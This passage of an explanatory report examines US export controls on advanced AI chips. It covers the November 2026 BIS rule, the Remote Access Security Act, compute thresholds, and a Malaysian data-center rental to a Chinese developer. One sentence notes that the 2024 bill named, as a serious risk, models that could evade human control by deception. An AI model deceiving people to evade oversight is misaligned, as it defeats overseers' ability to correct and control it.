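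The November rule covers advanced chips going into data centers outside the United States and the Chinese companies that use them there. In the reported exchange, Anwar didn't mention who may rent computing power in Malaysia. He may have been describing a separate demand from the trade talks, or conflating two subjects. His words are poor evidence that Malaysia has accepted or rejected the limits on Chinese tenants. The US licence requirement applies to the chips and the companies that handle them, so it doesn't depend on his consent.

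### What Malaysia could lose

Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) across 86 projects, according to MIDA figures in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). The United States was the largest foreign investor in Malaysia over the period, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with around RM38 billion each.

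Much of the approved investment has yet to be spent. Only about 55 of the 117 approved data centers were operating in November 2026. The new rule therefore threatens future projects at least as much as existing business.

The most pessimistic forecast comes from an unnamed source in Shanghai who used to manage a data center project in Malaysia. He told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said operators had signed up for large amounts of electricity and reserved half of the capacity for Chinese clients, so his estimate seems to assume that nearly all of that demand will disappear. He also said operators reserved power early to lock in the price and were willing to pay a penalty if they didn't use it, so some of that capacity might never have been built even without the US rule.

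Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, said money had not left the Johor market, but projects that relied heavily on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply with US rules could struggle to find funding. Industry sources expected data centers with established clients and a wider range of services to suffer less, since Malaysia also hosts cloud computing for social media and e-commerce. Much of that work does not need the most advanced chips.

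The view that only some operators will lose business is more convincing than the forecast that half the capacity will disappear. An operator with American or local tenants can still apply for a US licence and fill its data centre, while one that built for a single Chinese developer may have to find a new customer for the whole site. Malaysia's total loss depends on how many of the approved projects rely on a single Chinese developer, and the published investment figures do not break projects down by customer.

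## How has the United States tried to close the gap, and would it have stopped this job?

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill still before the Senate, would let BIS control the use of chips over a network. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule, which is in force, controls the supply of chips to data centers that serve Chinese companies. The rule would probably have required a licence for the job in Malaysia, but the bill's definition of remote access could leave out engineers who fly to the chips.

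### The Remote Access Security Act

The U.S. House of Representatives passed the first version of the *Remote Access Security Act* on 9 September 2024, but the bill lapsed when the Senate did not take it up before that Congress ended. Members introduced a revised version in April 2025. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee.

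The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, listed it among upcoming legislation. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the House will have to start again.

Congress has become more favourable to the bill. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (CNA, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that there was growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China. Senators were also considering chip controls for the annual defense bill. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes two proposals, neither of which covers renting. One would ban exports of certain very powerful chips to countries of concern, and the other would require chips to carry mechanisms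 that can reveal diversion.

The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS may regulate, but it would not ban anything by itself. BIS would still have to write the rules and keep two congressional committees informed, though it wouldn't need their approval. The penalties would apply to those who provide remote access as well as those who use it. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* points out that BIS could also pursue non-US parties, which would include a Malaysian data center.

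Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* of 2026, access to an item counts as remote if:

- a foreign person gets access, at least negligently, to an item under US export jurisdiction;
- the access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service;
- it comes "from a location other than where the item is physically located"; and
- the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

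Engineers at a terminal inside the data center use a network connection to reach the servers, but they are in the same location as the chips, so on the ordinary meaning of the words they don't have remote access. The definition would probably have covered them if they had worked from an office across Kuala Lumpur, or covered colleagues in Beijing if they had logged in to check on the run, though the bill doesn't say whether "location" means a building, a city or a country.

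The 2024 version had the same weakness. It was also harder to apply to ordinary commercial work, because its examples of serious risks included training a model that could help people make weapons of mass destruction or could evade human control by deception. The 2026 version drops the examples and leaves the judgement to the Secretary. Most Chinese tenants, including INF Tech in Jakarta, use their chips remotely and would fall within either definition if the government found the risk serious enough. A company willing to keep staff at the data center might fall outside both definitions.

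### What the November 2026 rule requires

In a press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The licence requirement restricts access to computing power through the chips, which BIS already had the power to control. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or someone acting for it, "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing power. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is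 headquartered in one of those places. BIS decides applications case by case.

Selling computing time is still not an export in itself. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. But if a data center buys chips for American customers and later switches the chips to Chinese customers, the switch now counts as a transfer, and the data center's owner or operator must get a licence for it. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if whoever holds the chips had no part in the original sale.

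Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already on their way on 19 November have until 21 December to arrive, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the article by Nanos and colleagues.

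BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people in online shops and on social media, from the requirement because it says they don't pose the same security threat. The exemption matters to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main businesses depend on recommendations. But it is hard to police because the same GPUs can run a recommender one week and train a language model the next, so a company renting them out has to know what its customer is doing with them.

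A second licence requirement applies to advanced chips sent to or transferred within Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. It applies regardless of who the data center's customers are. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports.

The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change these terms.

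### How many chips are too many?

A "significant" volume is more than 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP). Under BIS's existing instructions for licence applications, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the aggregate is the sum of every chip's TPP. The H100's TPP of about 15,800 is consistent with Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. The older A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992.

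The table applies these numbers to the estimate of 2,400 GPUs in 300 servers, and adds the B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

| Chip | TPP per chip | TPP of 2,400 chips | Most eight-chip servers within the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 11.98 million | 300 |
| H100 (2022) | about 15,800 | 38 million | 94 |
| B200 (2024) | about 36,000 | 86 million | 41 |

The cluster would have been at more than three times the threshold with H100s and just under it with A100s, where one more server would have put it over. Huang and Lin don't specify the type of chip or the exact number of servers, so it's unclear whether the cluster crossed the threshold. H100s or something similar are more likely, because the A100 was nearly five years old by March 2025 and Malaysian data centers were then filling up with newer chips.

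It is also unclear how the rule counts several Chinese tenants in one data center. BIS refers in one place to access for "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies". If each tenant has its own allowance, ten Chinese companies could rent 90 H100 servers each without a licence. If BIS adds them together, the second tenant would take the data center over the threshold. Morrison Foerster seems to assume that the total counts, since it advises operators to consider separating computing for Chinese customers from the rest, and a cautious operator would assume the same. On that reading, even 300 servers with A100s would have needed a licence if the data center had any other sizeable Chinese customer.

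Operators can't avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer's computing across several sites, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. These share work and data over a network as if they were one facility.

TPP measures speed, though, and the threshold doesn't limit how long a customer may use the chips. A customer with 94 H100 servers, just under the threshold, could complete a training run as large as DeepSeek-V3's in about five months, compared with 48 days on the full 300 servers. The threshold would slow such a run but not prevent it.

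### Applying the rule to the job

If the same companies tried this today, a Malaysian-owned data center would first need a US licence to import the servers, whatever chips they contained and whoever would use them. BIS could refuse the licence or attach conditions about tenants. A US-owned data center would be exempt from this requirement, but would still be subject to the separate requirement on serving Chinese companies.

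If the servers were already in Malaysia and held H100s, the data center would need a licence to start providing them to the Chinese developer. The engineers' presence on site would not change this, because the rule covers direct as well as indirect access and, unlike the bill, does not require a network connection from another location. BIS describes its target as data centers that "remotely supply" computing power, and a defence lawyer might be able to use that wording, but the licence requirement itself is not limited to remote supply.

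Renting through a local company would not have taken the deal outside the rule either. If the developer owned the offshore holding company above the local one, the ultimate parent was in China. If someone else held the shares on the developer's behalf, the data center was still providing computing power "for" a Chinese company, at least indirectly. BIS also expects data centers and exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls the company named on the lease.

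The arrangement might still have disguised the Chinese user. A supplier breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" of that user, and an Nvidia distributor that saw three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent might only have suspected there was one. The data center could not have claimed ignorance, because it had asked for the change itself. It would have been knowingly breaking US law and risking its supply of Nvidia chips for one customer.

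The developer's best legal defence would have been the recommender exemption. A shopping or video app might train a recommender on images and video clips, and nobody has reported what the model was for. Without the exemption, the job would have needed a licence under almost any reading of the known facts. Whether the rule would have stopped the job depends on how willing the data center was to break the law and whether a supplier or informant would have exposed the violation.

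### Were earlier rentals legal?

The rule has also reopened an argument about deals from before November 2026. BIS says earlier law already required a licence to export advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" D:5 countries or Macau. Read broadly, "for" could cover chips that a data center bought to serve a particular Chinese tenant. INF Tech's deal could then have needed a licence, since Indosat bought its Blackwell racks only after INF Tech had signed a contract. It is less clear whether the Malaysian rental would have needed one, because Huang and Lin do not report whether the data center bought the 300 servers for the Chinese developer or already had them.

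Lawyers at Morrison Foerster and Wiley doubt that the old controls covered ordinary rentals, and the rule offers some support for their view. BIS gave existing providers 90 days to apply for a licence, which would be strange if they had been breaking the law for years. The House has also voted twice to give BIS explicit power over remote access, and would have had less reason to do so if existing controls already covered these rentals.

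The lawyers have the stronger case, particularly for a data center that rented out chips it already owned. But the US government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so it could pursue a data center or its supplier over a 2025 deal until 2030.

### The case for and against controlling rentals

Supporters of the rule argue that keeping chips out of China achieves little if Chinese companies can rent them in nearby countries. BIS is concerned that rented chips can train and run models for cyber-espionage, disinformation and weapons development. One reply is that renting is the safer form of access, because the chips stay outside China and the owner can cut off the customer's access. This is an advantage over smuggling, but it matters much less once training has finished, because the customer can keep the model's weights, as the engineers in Malaysia did.

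Nvidia has long objected that US chip controls hand its market to Chinese chipmakers, and in May 2025 Huang called the controls a failure that had spurred Chinese rivals on. But Chinese companies went to great trouble to rent Nvidia chips abroad, and paid well above list price for smuggled ones, when they could have bought from Huawei. For now, Chinese hardware does not seem to be an adequate substitute for Nvidia's in training, though it could become one sooner if Chinese developers have no alternative. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move training back to China and use overseas data centers mainly to run finished models.

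US policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China. A Chinese company can therefore apply to have some chips sent to China on the same formal terms that a Malaysian data center now faces when it serves that company.

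The controls also burden friendly countries. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule's caps would drive US partners towards Chinese suppliers. The new rule singles out far fewer countries, but in those five it treats local companies worse than American ones. For example, a Malaysian operator needs a licence for its chips even if it has no Chinese customers, while an American competitor in Malaysia does not.

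BIS justifies this by the risk of diversion, and trade data give some support for that concern. Nanos and colleagues found that servers recorded as moving from Malaysia and Indonesia to China had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is far too high for ordinary machines. The customs category also includes servers that need no licence, so the data can't show how many restricted chips the shipments contained. Because the data are evidence of smuggling, they support checks on where chips go more than limits on who may rent them.

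The objection that rentals are hard to control is more persuasive. BIS has to find out who is behind a tenant, what the tenant is running and how many chips it is using, mostly in buildings outside US jurisdiction. The rule also doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exported. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centers there and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close that gap, which is probably the best argument for passing it now that the rule is in force.

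### What suppliers did next

In the first weeks, companies in the supply chain did much of the enforcing and went further than the rule required. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers were refusing to supply GPUs to specialist cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms. The rule allows such rentals up to the threshold, and above it with a licence. A few weeks earlier, Nvidia's quota had let its partners rent almost half their capacity to Chinese customers.

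Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries under the rule, according to a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Banks paused loans for related projects, and data centers that had signed Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Selling them is now difficult because a sale to another local company is an in-country transfer that needs its own licence.

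SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That is about ten times the reported value of Tencent's deal for chips in Japan. SemiAnalysis published the figure just over two weeks after the rule took effect, when data centers had barely had time to apply for licences. Some of the business may return if BIS grants those licences.
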